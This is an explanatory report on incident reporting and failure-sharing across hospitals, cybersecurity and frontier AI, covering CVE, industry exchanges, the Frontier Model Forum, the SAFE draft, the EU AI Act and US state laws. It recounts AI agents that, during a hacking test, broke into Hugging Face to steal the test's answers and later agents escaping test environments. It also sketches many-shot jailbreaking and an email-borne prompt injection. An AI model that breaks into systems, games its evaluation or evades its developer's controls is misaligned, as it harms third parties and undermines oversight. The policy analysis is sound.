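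A high number of reports can also be a good sign. In 2009 Allen Hutchinson and colleagues found that English hospitals with higher reporting rates tended to have staff who rated their safety culture better, but they found no link between reporting rates and death rates. In 2015 Charitini Stavropoulou and colleagues reviewed 43 studies of incident reporting. They found that reports had led hospitals to change particular procedures, but they found little evidence that patients fared better as a result.

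American hospitals became safer by some measures. Noel Eldridge and colleagues (2022) studied the records of about 245,000 patients and found that adverse events among people admitted with heart attacks fell from 218 per 1,000 stays in 2010 to 139 in 2019. They found similar declines for heart failure, pneumonia and major surgery. But over those years hospitals also adopted electronic prescribing and better infection control, and Medicare began to penalise hospitals with high rates of some complications. Nobody has separated the effect of reporting from the effects of these other changes.

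England has since moved closer to what Macrae recommended. Under a framework the National Health Service published in 2022, hospitals choose which incidents to investigate in depth based on what they might learn, instead of investigating every event above a set level of harm. A national body, modelled partly on air accident investigators, also studies safety problems across many hospitals without assigning blame. By law, it must keep most of what witnesses tell it confidential.

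### Confidential reports about AI

In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, released *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, guidance for hospitals that use AI (AHA, *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*, 2025). It covers administrative tools as well as clinical ones, so it applies to AI scribes that the FDA doesn't regulate.

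It recommends that hospitals record AI errors and near misses in the systems they already use for other safety events. Its examples include unsafe recommendations, biased output and a tool that gets much worse after an update. Hospitals should then send the details, without names, to an independent organisation that can look for patterns and warn others. A patient safety organisation could do this, and the coalition was planning a registry of its own. If the AI is a regulated device, the hospital should also report the problem through the FDA's system.

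The Joint Commission and the coalition chose voluntary reporting because they feared that new rules would slow innovation. Hospitals may also be more candid if nobody can identify them. But hospital staff can report an AI error only if they recognise it.

The guidance partly addresses this by asking hospitals to monitor AI tools after adopting them, and to check the ones closest to decisions about care more often. It treats documentation as lower risk and suggests only periodic checks. Those may not be enough for a scribe, since a doctor or pharmacist may later act on a dose in the note. A hospital could check a sample of notes against the recordings and also review the notes of every patient who needed vitamin K.

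The reporting advice also doesn't list the technical details a hospital should send. A patient safety organisation that received forty reports of a wrong dose would need the model version, the transcript and the draft note from each hospital to tell which reports came from the same fault.

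## How do competitors share failures in cybersecurity, and do AI developers do the same?

If hackers break into forty hospitals through the same software flaw, the hospitals can soon tell that they have the same problem, because the flaw has a public number. Forty hospitals whose scribes drop the same decimal point have nothing similar. Cybersecurity has three systems for sharing failures:

| | What a record describes | Who contributes | Who can read it |
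|---|---|---|---|
| **Public catalogue of flaws** | A weakness in a product | Software makers and researchers | Anyone |
| **Industry exchange** | Signs of an attack, such as a malicious web address | Members | Members, and sometimes the government |
| **Mandatory incident report** | A break-in or an attack on a product | The organisation attacked or the product's maker | Government agencies |

### A public number for each flaw

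MITRE has run the catalogue, called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), since 1999 with US government money. Before that, two security products could use different names for the same flaw, so customers couldn't tell whether they had one problem or two.

Someone who finds a software flaw normally tells the maker privately and gives it time, often 90 days, to write a fix. The maker, or another of the more than 400 organisations that can assign CVE numbers, reserves a number for the flaw and later publishes a short record describing it and listing the affected versions. A hospital can then use its security software to search its computers for those versions. Microsoft and Google both take part, although they are rivals. Refusing would gain them little, since the person who found the flaw can publish it anyway.

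In December 2021, researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many thousands of products use to write their logs. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to log a particular line of text. Every affected company could refer to the flaw by the same number, CVE-2021-44228. CVE counts a flaw once, however many organisations it harms. Under that rule, forty wrong doses with the same cause would count as one incident. But CVE doesn't count the victims. When a government board reviewed the Log4j episode in 2022, it found no authoritative source on how widely attackers had used the flaw.

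Some AI flaws have CVE numbers. The Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw that Ezell and colleagues studied is CVE-2025-32711, but its record doesn't explain why the assistant followed instructions in a malicious email.

Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that established disclosure practice and AI security are diverging. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, shows why. The same prompt may work on four companies' models, but only some of the time, and retraining may make it work less often without stopping it. A record that lists one product and its faulty versions can't describe this well. The dropped decimal point doesn't belong in the CVE catalogue, which covers only weaknesses that somebody could exploit to compromise a system.

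CVE has also had trouble with money and staff. In February 2024 the US standards agency, which adds severity scores and other details to the records, fell behind, leaving thousands without that analysis. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract to run the catalogue would expire the next day, which could have stopped a list that companies around the world relied on. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which pays for the catalogue, found the money for another 11 months at the last moment. Some members of CVE's board announced a foundation to take it over, and the EU opened its own vulnerability database that May. According to *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026), there was a plan in June 2026 to write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill.

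### Warnings between rivals

Banks, hospitals, airlines and other organisations exchange warnings through their industries' information sharing and analysis centres, which began to appear in the US after a presidential directive in 1998. Suppose a bank receives an email with a malicious attachment. Its security staff extract the sender's domain and a digital fingerprint of the file, remove customers' names, and mark who may see the warning. A red label, for example, limits it to the people in the conversation, while a green one lets it go to the wider community. The centre passes the warning on, and other banks block the domain and the file, perhaps within minutes.

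The bank has told its competitors about the attacker and very little about itself. It doesn't have to explain whether an employee opened the attachment or why the filter missed it. Sharing this warning takes a little staff time, whereas the invented report on the decimal fault would have cost its author $3 million. Rivals share so readily in cybersecurity in large part because they give up so little, which makes these exchanges a weaker model for AI failures than they first appear.

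Companies still worried that even these warnings could get them into trouble, so Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects two kinds of information. Cyber threat indicators describe an attack, a security flaw or the harm an attack did, and defensive measures are ways to detect or stop one. Before sharing, a company must remove any personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat. Client notes by the law firm Hunton and on the legal blog Inside Privacy describe protections covering liability, disclosure, legal privilege and use by regulators. The Act also has a clause on competition law:

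| What a company might fear | What the Act provides | Where the protection stops |
|---|---|---|
| A lawsuit over the act of sharing | Courts must dismiss it if the company followed the Act | Customers can still sue over the break-in itself |
| An antitrust case | Companies can exchange indicators, defences and help against attacks | No price-fixing or boycotts, and no exchange of prices, customer lists or future plans |
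| A public-records request | The government's copy is exempt | Doesn't stop a court from ordering the company to produce its own records |
| Punishment by a regulator | Agencies can't use the shared information to regulate the sender's lawful activities | Agencies can use it to inform new security rules |
| Loss of privilege | Giving the information to the federal government doesn't waive it | Doesn't cover giving it to another company |

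The Act expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it in November until 30 January 2026 and, after a lapse of a few days, renewed it until the end of September. The second renewal was retroactive to the original expiry date, according to a law firm's article, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Another extension runs to 11 December 2026.

Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that 35 business groups want the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act renewed for ten years. The House's defence bill includes a ten-year renewal, but the Senate's doesn't. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, won't support a long renewal without a provision on free speech. His complaint is about past work on disinformation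 by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares the abbreviation CISA with the Act but is otherwise separate from it.

Companies could keep sharing during the lapses, but without the Act's protections, according to a client note on Mondaq. Retroactive protection helps only the companies that took that risk. After the first revival, the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported that businesses that had stopped sharing might not start again because the Act would soon expire again.

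The sharing has prevented some harm. In 2023 CISA sent more than 1,200 warnings to organisations that seemed to be in the early stages of a ransomware attack, before criminals had locked their files. Many of those warnings were based on tips from security companies and researchers.

The agency's automated exchange did much worse. In 2024 the homeland security department's inspector general found that the number of indicators shared through it fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because another federal agency had stopped contributing. The 2015 Act was in force throughout that period, and its legal protection made sharing safer but didn't give anyone a strong reason to share.

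### Reports the law demands

Congress went further in 2022 with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). It will require organisations in industries such as energy, banking and health care to report serious break-ins. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, instead puts the duty on companies that make hardware and software:

| | CIRCIA (US) | Cyber Resilience Act (EU) |
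|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | The organisation attacked | The product's manufacturer |
| **What they report** | Substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments | Flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents affecting a product's security |
| **First deadline** | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a ransom payment | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for more detail |
| **Later reports** | Updates until the incident is over | 14 days after a fix is available for a flaw, or a month after the detailed report for an incident |
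| **Status** | Final rule under White House review in November 2026 | Reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026 |

Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that CISA proposed the detailed rule under CIRCIA in April 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version, and sent that version to the White House on 1 October 2026. Many commenters had asked for a narrower scope and less overlap with other reporting rules. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

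Under the 2024 proposal, organisations would have to keep logs and other evidence of an incident for at least two years. AI developers typically delete ordinary API exchanges after about a month. CIRCIA also protects those who report. Regulators generally can't punish a company with information they obtained only from its report, and plaintiffs can't obtain documents that it wrote solely to prepare one, though they can still seek the underlying logs. The Cyber Resilience Act gives less protection, providing only that notifying doesn't in itself increase the manufacturer's liability.

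CISA is trying to make the reports easier to compare. In November 2026 it introduced a form that describes attackers' behaviour using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard list of hacking techniques. According to Mascellino, the agency expects better data to help it connect incidents that would otherwise look unrelated. AI has no equally settled vocabulary for failures, so one scribe vendor might report a "transcription error" and another a "hallucination" without either discovering that they have the same fault.

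Neither law would cover the warfarin overdose. The 2024 proposal would make hospitals with 100 or more beds report a ransomware attack, but a scribe that writes the wrong dose hasn't breached a computer system. The EU law defines an actively exploited flaw as one that a malicious actor has used without the system owner's permission, and the scribe's error involved no such actor.

### The board that investigated Microsoft

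For three years, cybersecurity also had a small equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which wrote the 2022 Log4j review, had up to 20 members from government and industry but could not compel anyone to give evidence.

Its best report was about a Chinese group that broke into email accounts at 22 organisations in 2023, including that of the US commerce secretary. The hackers had obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge the credentials that prove who a user is. The State Department discovered the break-in using detailed email logs that Microsoft sold only with its more expensive licences at the time. Victims without those logs were much less likely to notice the break-in. Microsoft agreed soon afterwards to give more customers such logs at no extra charge.

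In 2024 the board concluded that the break-in was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also found that Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key. The company had published a likely explanation in September 2023, later realised that it had no evidence for part of it, and corrected it only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Outsiders would probably have kept believing the original explanation if nobody had been able to question the company about its records.

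In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including those of the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board had published three reports. The dismissals ended its unfinished investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had penetrated American telephone companies.

### What six AI developers tell one another

AI developers have an exchange of their own. The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit that leading developers founded in 2023 and continue to support. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, listed its six members for Congress in June 2026 as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All its members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing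 Agreement* sets out three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws**, such as jailbreaks or corrupted training data.
- **Threats**, such as groups that try to break into or manipulate a model, and the methods they use.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as an ability to help develop biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously in ways that could cause large-scale harm.

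Developers had already shared flaws like these informally. In April 2024 Anthropic published a technique called many-shot jailbreaking, in which the attacker fills a long prompt with invented conversations where an assistant answers dangerous questions. After enough examples, the model becomes more likely to answer a real one. Anthropic said it had told researchers at competing companies before publishing. Those companies could then test the same prompts on their own models. Anthropic lost little by helping them because the weakness affected the whole industry.

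The agreement also restricts what a member can do with information it receives. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all limited to safety or security. A company can use a rival's jailbreak to build a test, improve its monitoring, plan for incidents or generate training data that closes a known safety gap. It can't use the information just to make a more attractive product. This restriction may be hard to follow, because the engineers who learn from a rival's jailbreak may also work on the model's other abilities.

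The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 describes members exchanging information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. By May, the Forum had credited the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Members had also used it to develop guidance and test data on prompts that could have both legitimate and dangerous uses in biology or cybersecurity.

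None of these statements includes the number of reports or an example of a repair. They also leave unclear whether all six companies contribute or some mostly read what the others send. That matters because, as in the earlier example of ten developers, a company that only reads reports does better than one that also writes them. Aviation's confidential system for pilots publishes monthly counts and many of the reports themselves, with names removed. The Forum has good reason not to publish working jailbreaks, but it could publish how many it received and how many members fixed their models.

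The exchange may also protect the members' business. According to *Frontier Model Forum*, a blog post relaying Bloomberg's reporting, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum in April 2026 to share ways of detecting "adversarial distillation" by Chinese companies. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. A copy might lack the original's safeguards, so there is a safety argument for stopping it, but the original's owner also has a commercial interest in limiting competition.

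The Forum wants to keep this exchange separate from mandatory reporting. It argues that companies will share less if taking part can trigger a legal duty to report, and that near misses are generally better suited to voluntary channels. Aviation partly supports this, because pilots trusted a reporting system only after NASA took it over from their regulator. But the EU requires people in aviation to report near misses, and protects them from most punishment when they do. The Forum's members are also the companies that broad reporting laws would cover. And a voluntary exchange among six companies gives governments no way to find out what the companies choose not to share.

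### The draft exchange for AI agents

On 4 August 2026 a different group proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would have a broader membership and much firmer duties. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) introduced the draft. Contributors included Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat and Hugging Face, whose servers OpenAI's agents had broken into. The contributors belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations.

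According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), a member would have to report an incident if an AI system did any of the following:

- It accessed or exploited another organisation's system without authorisation.
- It breached confidential information.
- It went on probing a live system after its operator suspected that this was unauthorised.

Members would also report certain near misses. They would preserve the prompts, the record of the agent's steps, its calls to other software, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used. These records would include much of what Ezell and colleagues want for investigations of agents.

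The draft makes no exception for accidents during testing. "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," it states, according to Axios. A developer that believed its agent was attacking a simulated company would still have to report an attack on a real one.

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notifies customers if there is a credible exposure of data |
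| 4 business days | Sends SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Provides an update on repairs |

The 72-hour deadline comes from Cybersecurity Dive's account of the draft. SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend defences. Where appropriate, it could also publish tests, detection rules and model settings that other organisations could use directly. Governments could observe SAFE but not control it, and the Linux Foundation wants no single vendor or industry group to control the findings.

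SAFE only partly resembles NASA's reporting system for pilots, to which the proposal's supporters compare it. The Linux Foundation describes NASA's system as one for analysing flight accidents, but it mainly handles near misses. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared the software around an agent, which can record everything the agent does, to a flight recorder, a comparison that fits accident investigation better than pilot reporting. Pilots also have penalties waived for reporting, while the draft has no formal safe harbour. A company would promise to document its agent's break-in within days and perhaps publish an account within a month, with no assurance that the victim's lawyers wouldn't use it.

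Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. The warnings that cybersecurity companies already exchange give some grounds for hope, but they mostly concern attackers, while a SAFE report would describe the member's own agent attacking somebody else. Lawyers for hacked companies already discourage written reports, even though their clients are the victims.

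The alliance was also missing some big names when Nvidia launched it in July 2026 (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*). In September 2026 SAFE was still a draft, and the Open Secure AI Alliance was inviting comments on it in *AI security has to be built in the open*.

### When sharing breaks competition law

Competition law allows rivals to discuss a safety problem but forbids them to use the discussion to compete less. American courts generally weigh the benefits of sharing information against its likely effect on competition. They are more suspicious if the information reveals current or future prices, output or plans, if it identifies individual companies, and if a few companies dominate the market, as they clearly do in frontier AI. EU law is similar, and a single meeting can sometimes break it.

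A case about diesel cars shows how competitors' cooperation can be legal in some areas and illegal in others. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. They and Daimler had met to discuss technology for cleaning exhaust fumes and agreed not to compete by cleaning them better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the arrangement. The Commission did not object to some of their other joint work, such as a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid and a shared software platform for dosing it.

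By the same reasoning, ten scribe developers could tell one another that "1.0 mg" sometimes becomes "10 mg" and share a test that detects the fault. Agreeing not to fix it before June, or not to advertise an error rate below 1%, would get them into trouble.

Failure rates are harder to share because they need a denominator, such as the number of notes each vendor's product writes every month. That number is close to a sales figure, and a breakdown by hospital would amount to a customer list. A neutral organisation could collect the numbers and publish only the total, much as MITRE does with airlines' data. But in a market with only two or three vendors, each could subtract its own figures from the total and learn much about the others.

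The 2015 Act's exemption from competition law should protect American AI developers who share details of a jailbreak that attackers use to steal data, as long as the Act remains in force. It's less clear that the exemption covers a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, because the user may not be trying to harm any computer system or the information on it. The Act doesn't cover a model error such as a dropped decimal point.

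For anything outside it, developers have to rely on ordinary competition law and legal advice. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of cyber-threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, since the information is usually technical. The same reasoning ought to apply to a technical report about a dosing error, but the statement doesn't guarantee that. Companies can also register a joint research venture under a separate US law, which limits antitrust plaintiffs to their actual losses instead of triple damages.

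The Frontier Model Forum says its legal and technical arrangements ensure compliance with competition law. Restricting the exchange to six large companies makes it easier to control what they discuss. It also means a smaller competitor may keep selling a model with a flaw that all six have already fixed.

### Failures without an attacker

Most of these arrangements assume that somebody is attacking a computer system or that a model could cause a catastrophe. The table compares how five invented failures would probably fare:

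| Failure | CVE | 2015 Act | Forum agreement | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers steal recordings through a flaw in a scribe's server | Yes | Yes | No | Only if an AI agent was involved |
| A jailbreak gets a model to explain how to make a biological weapon | Unlikely | Unclear | Yes | No |
| A developer's agent breaks into another company's server | Only a software flaw it used | Technical details of the attack | Yes, as a dangerous capability | Yes |
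| A scribe writes 10 mg instead of 1.0 mg | No | No | Unlikely | No |
| A hiring tool ranks women below equally qualified men | No | No | Unlikely | No |

The Forum's wording could cover some everyday errors. Its first category includes weaknesses that compromise a model's "intended functionality", and a scribe that drops decimal points isn't functioning as intended. But the Forum describes the agreement as narrowly scoped to national security and public safety, and says narrow categories make the information more useful to the specialists who receive it. A security team watching for weapons-related jailbreaks would probably have little use for a rival's reports of thousands of wrong doses.

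Bias is even harder to report through shared warnings. An engineer can block a malicious web address after seeing it once, but one rejected job applicant doesn't show that a hiring tool is biased. Detecting bias requires the results for many applicants, along with personal details such as sex or ethnicity, which companies remove before sharing a warning.

A newer system, FLARE-AI, accepts everyday failures too. Its creators introduced it in July 2026 in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). They point out that people now tend to report a flaw to a single company even when it affects many. FLARE-AI lets anyone report a flaw or incident in a general-purpose AI system and is designed to send that one report to every organisation that needs it. A doctor who noticed the wrong dose could use it to alert several developers at once, but at launch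 only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports.

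## What must AI developers report to governments?

Companies join the Frontier Model Forum voluntarily, as doctors do when they use FLARE-AI. But since 2024, the EU and three American states have passed laws that require some AI companies to report failures to a government. The EU's AI Act has one reporting rule for AI systems that do sensitive jobs and another for the most capable general-purpose models. The state laws cover only frontier models.

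| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | Developer of a frontier model | Developer of a frontier model |
| **Trigger** | Serious incident | Serious incident, which under the Code includes a serious cybersecurity breach | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident, with the same definition |
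| **Deadline** | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; the Code specifies 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| **Contents** | The incident and its link to the AI system, then an investigation and repairs | Chain of events, root cause, the model's role and the response | Date, reason it qualifies, short description, and whether it involved internal use | Little more than a date and a summary |
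| **Who may see it** | National authorities and the European Commission | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's emergency office, which may pass it to other officials | State officials |
| **Maximum penalty** | Set nationally; the Act's ceiling for most breaches of company duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | In New York, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
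| **Start date** | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

### High-risk systems in the EU

High-risk systems under the AI Act include software that screens job applicants, decides who gets credit or helps run an electricity grid. They also include AI in some regulated products, such as many medical devices. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. In a chain like the one in the warfarin case, the provider would usually be the vendor, not the company that trained the underlying model.

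A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- Death or serious harm to someone's health.
- Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- A breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.
- Serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" matters because many AI systems only give advice that a person then acts on. The result involving fundamental rights also covers failures that injure nobody. If a hiring tool ranked women below equally qualified men in breach of EU discrimination law, its provider could have to report that failure, which the state laws don't cover.

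A provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case before the deadline. It can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that might hamper later analysis of the cause. This would help when a developer would otherwise update a model before the regulator sees it. Article 26 also requires deployers that identify a serious incident while using a high-risk system to tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

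The warfarin scribe probably falls outside these rules, since software that only drafts notes is unlikely to count as high-risk. If a regulator classed it as a high-risk medical device, the vendor would report the patient's bleed under the EU's medical-device rules instead. For such devices, Article 73 requires the vendor to report only fundamental-rights breaches.

None of this has much practical effect yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The reporting duty in Article 73 isn't postponed, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it covers almost nothing until the postponed provisions that define those systems take effect.

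### Six months of logs

The same delay applies to the AI Act's logging duties. Article 12 requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their working life. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the product after it goes on sale and check how it is operating. Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change that period.

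Six months is much longer than the month or so that developers typically store ordinary API exchanges. If a rejected job applicant complains after ten weeks, the hiring tool's logs should still exist. But they may not contain the evidence needed, because Article 12 lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people at a distance, such as live face recognition. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input that led to a match, and who checked the result. A vendor of any other system could argue that it only needs to log times, version numbers and error codes, not the full text of the model's inputs and outputs.

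The duties also cover only what each company controls. Suppose the hiring tool sends each CV to another company's language model. The tool's vendor must keep its own system's logs, but Article 19 doesn't require the model's developer to keep a matching record. The developer can still lawfully offer zero data retention, in which case the vendor would have to store the exchange itself.

### What the Code of Practice adds

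Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Their developers must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The article sets no fixed deadline for these reports.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out the details. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that hasn't signed still has to obey Article 55. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Under the Code, a developer sends its first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. It then sends an update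 at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It keeps the records for at least five years.

The contents overlap a good deal with what Ezell and colleagues want for agent incidents. The developer should reconstruct the chain of events, explain what the model produced and which inputs contributed, and identify any safeguards that failed or that someone bypassed. It should also describe related patterns from its monitoring, which can include data on near misses. A regulator can therefore learn about near misses through the Code, but only when they seem connected to a serious incident.

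Other developers won't normally see any of this. Article 78 obliges officials to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential information, and to ask companies only for data they strictly need. It allows the Commission and EU countries to share confidential material with foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, see this as a chance for the United States to learn from reports that its own laws may not require. But this sharing doesn't help a vendor in Lyon whose system has the same fault as one in Munich. The AI Act has no equivalent of the public databases where American regulators publish redacted reports of car crashes and device failures.

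### One definition in three states

California, New York and Illinois all use the term "critical safety incident", and according to Arnold and Llerena they define it identically. It covers four kinds of event:

1. Somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
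3. The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The first three categories require actual harm, so a developer wouldn't have to report the theft of its most powerful model under this definition if nobody had been hurt.

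A report under SB 53 can be very brief, because California's form has to ask for only the four items in the table. Reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, though the emergency office may share them with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. From 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary without names. If only one or two incidents qualify in a year, the summary can't contain much without revealing which company it concerns.

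SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined under it for failing to do so. A smaller company must still report if it has trained a sufficiently large model.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

Arnold and Llerena test the state definition on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents were after the answers to a test of their hacking ability. At least one of the models was unreleased, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Nobody died or suffered injury, which rules out the first three categories. The fourth has three elements, and a reportable incident must meet all of them:

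| Element | For reporting | Against reporting |
|---|---|---|
| **Deceptive techniques against the developer, to subvert its controls** | The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers | They may simply have used every available means, and the public evidence doesn't show that they tried to hide it |
| **Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour** | OpenAI set out to test hacking on specific tasks in a closed environment, and not an attack on a real company | The agents were in an evaluation of offensive hacking at the time |
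| **Materially increased catastrophic risk** | The agents planned and carried out a real attack without human direction | The financial harm was limited, and the event was far removed from mass injury or a billion-dollar loss |

Arnold and Llerena consider the second element arguably met and the third the hardest to satisfy. The case for the third is somewhat stronger than the small losses suggest, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes two routes to disaster that resemble this event: a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. But the definition also requires a foreseeable and material risk of catastrophic harm, and a lawyer for OpenAI could fairly say that a raid on a website for test answers doesn't demonstrate one.

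Requiring all three elements makes doubt add up quickly. Suppose a company's lawyers think that each is two-thirds likely to be met. If the three are independent, the chance that the company has a duty to report is

(2/3)<sup>3</sup> = 8/27, or about 30%.

Each element on its own looks more likely than not to be met, yet the lawyers can reasonably advise the company that it probably doesn't have to report.

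The definition is also circular in practice. To tell whether the agents deceived OpenAI, an outsider would need their logs and written reasoning, which OpenAI holds. Arnold and Llerena argue that the purpose of an incident report is to produce such information, so a law shouldn't require a company to have it before the duty to report begins. The company whose conduct is in question is also the first to decide whether the event qualifies, and if it decides that the event doesn't, state officials may never learn enough to disagree.

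*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reviewed the later cases in which AI agents left their test environments and concluded that none clearly met the states' definition. Even with a clearer duty to report, people might not have learned much about the Hugging Face case. Arnold and Llerena list questions that OpenAI's first announcement left open, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, whether the instructions had pushed the agents towards cheating, how long the break-in went unnoticed and whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before. A company could fill in every item on California's form without answering any of these questions.

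### The AI Office's inquiry

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the break-in, but Fischer and Presta report that the office judged the notification insufficient and opened an investigation. The investigation is an early test of Article 55, because the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026.

It isn't clear that OpenAI had to notify the office. The break-in caused no death or injury, and arguably none of the other three results in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice both count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Fischer and Presta point out that the guidelines aren't binding, but OpenAI signed the Code, which makes it awkward for the company to argue that such breaches don't count.

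OpenAI could also argue that the incident is exempt. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents were in an internal test and used at least one unreleased model. But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the attack on Hugging Face happened on the real internet. If the exemption applied even here, the Act wouldn't cover failures of the newest models while only their developer can see them.

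If the Commission rules that the notification gave too little detail, developers will learn how much Article 55 requires. If OpenAI wins on either of its possible defences, Europe's reporting rule for frontier models will prove nearly as narrow as the American ones.

### What Washington asks for

The US has no federal law of this kind. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that a developer that finds alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it unless the behaviour exposes private data, affects investors, harms consumers or triggers a rule for a particular industry. Several older laws cover part of the ground:

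| Existing law | When a company must disclose | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Securities rules | Within four business days of deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material to investors | Incidents at companies that don't have public investors, and those too small to affect the share price |
| State data-breach laws | When certain kinds of personal information are exposed | A break-in that takes only test answers |
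| Federal privacy rules for health care and finance | When somebody compromises personal information in those industries | Failures that don't involve such information |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also pursue a company that conceals known dangers or makes false claims about its safeguards. That discourages lying, but it doesn't require a company to disclose anything unprompted. Congress has considered a bill that would make developers report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, before anyone gets hurt. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", according to Merken and Scarcella.

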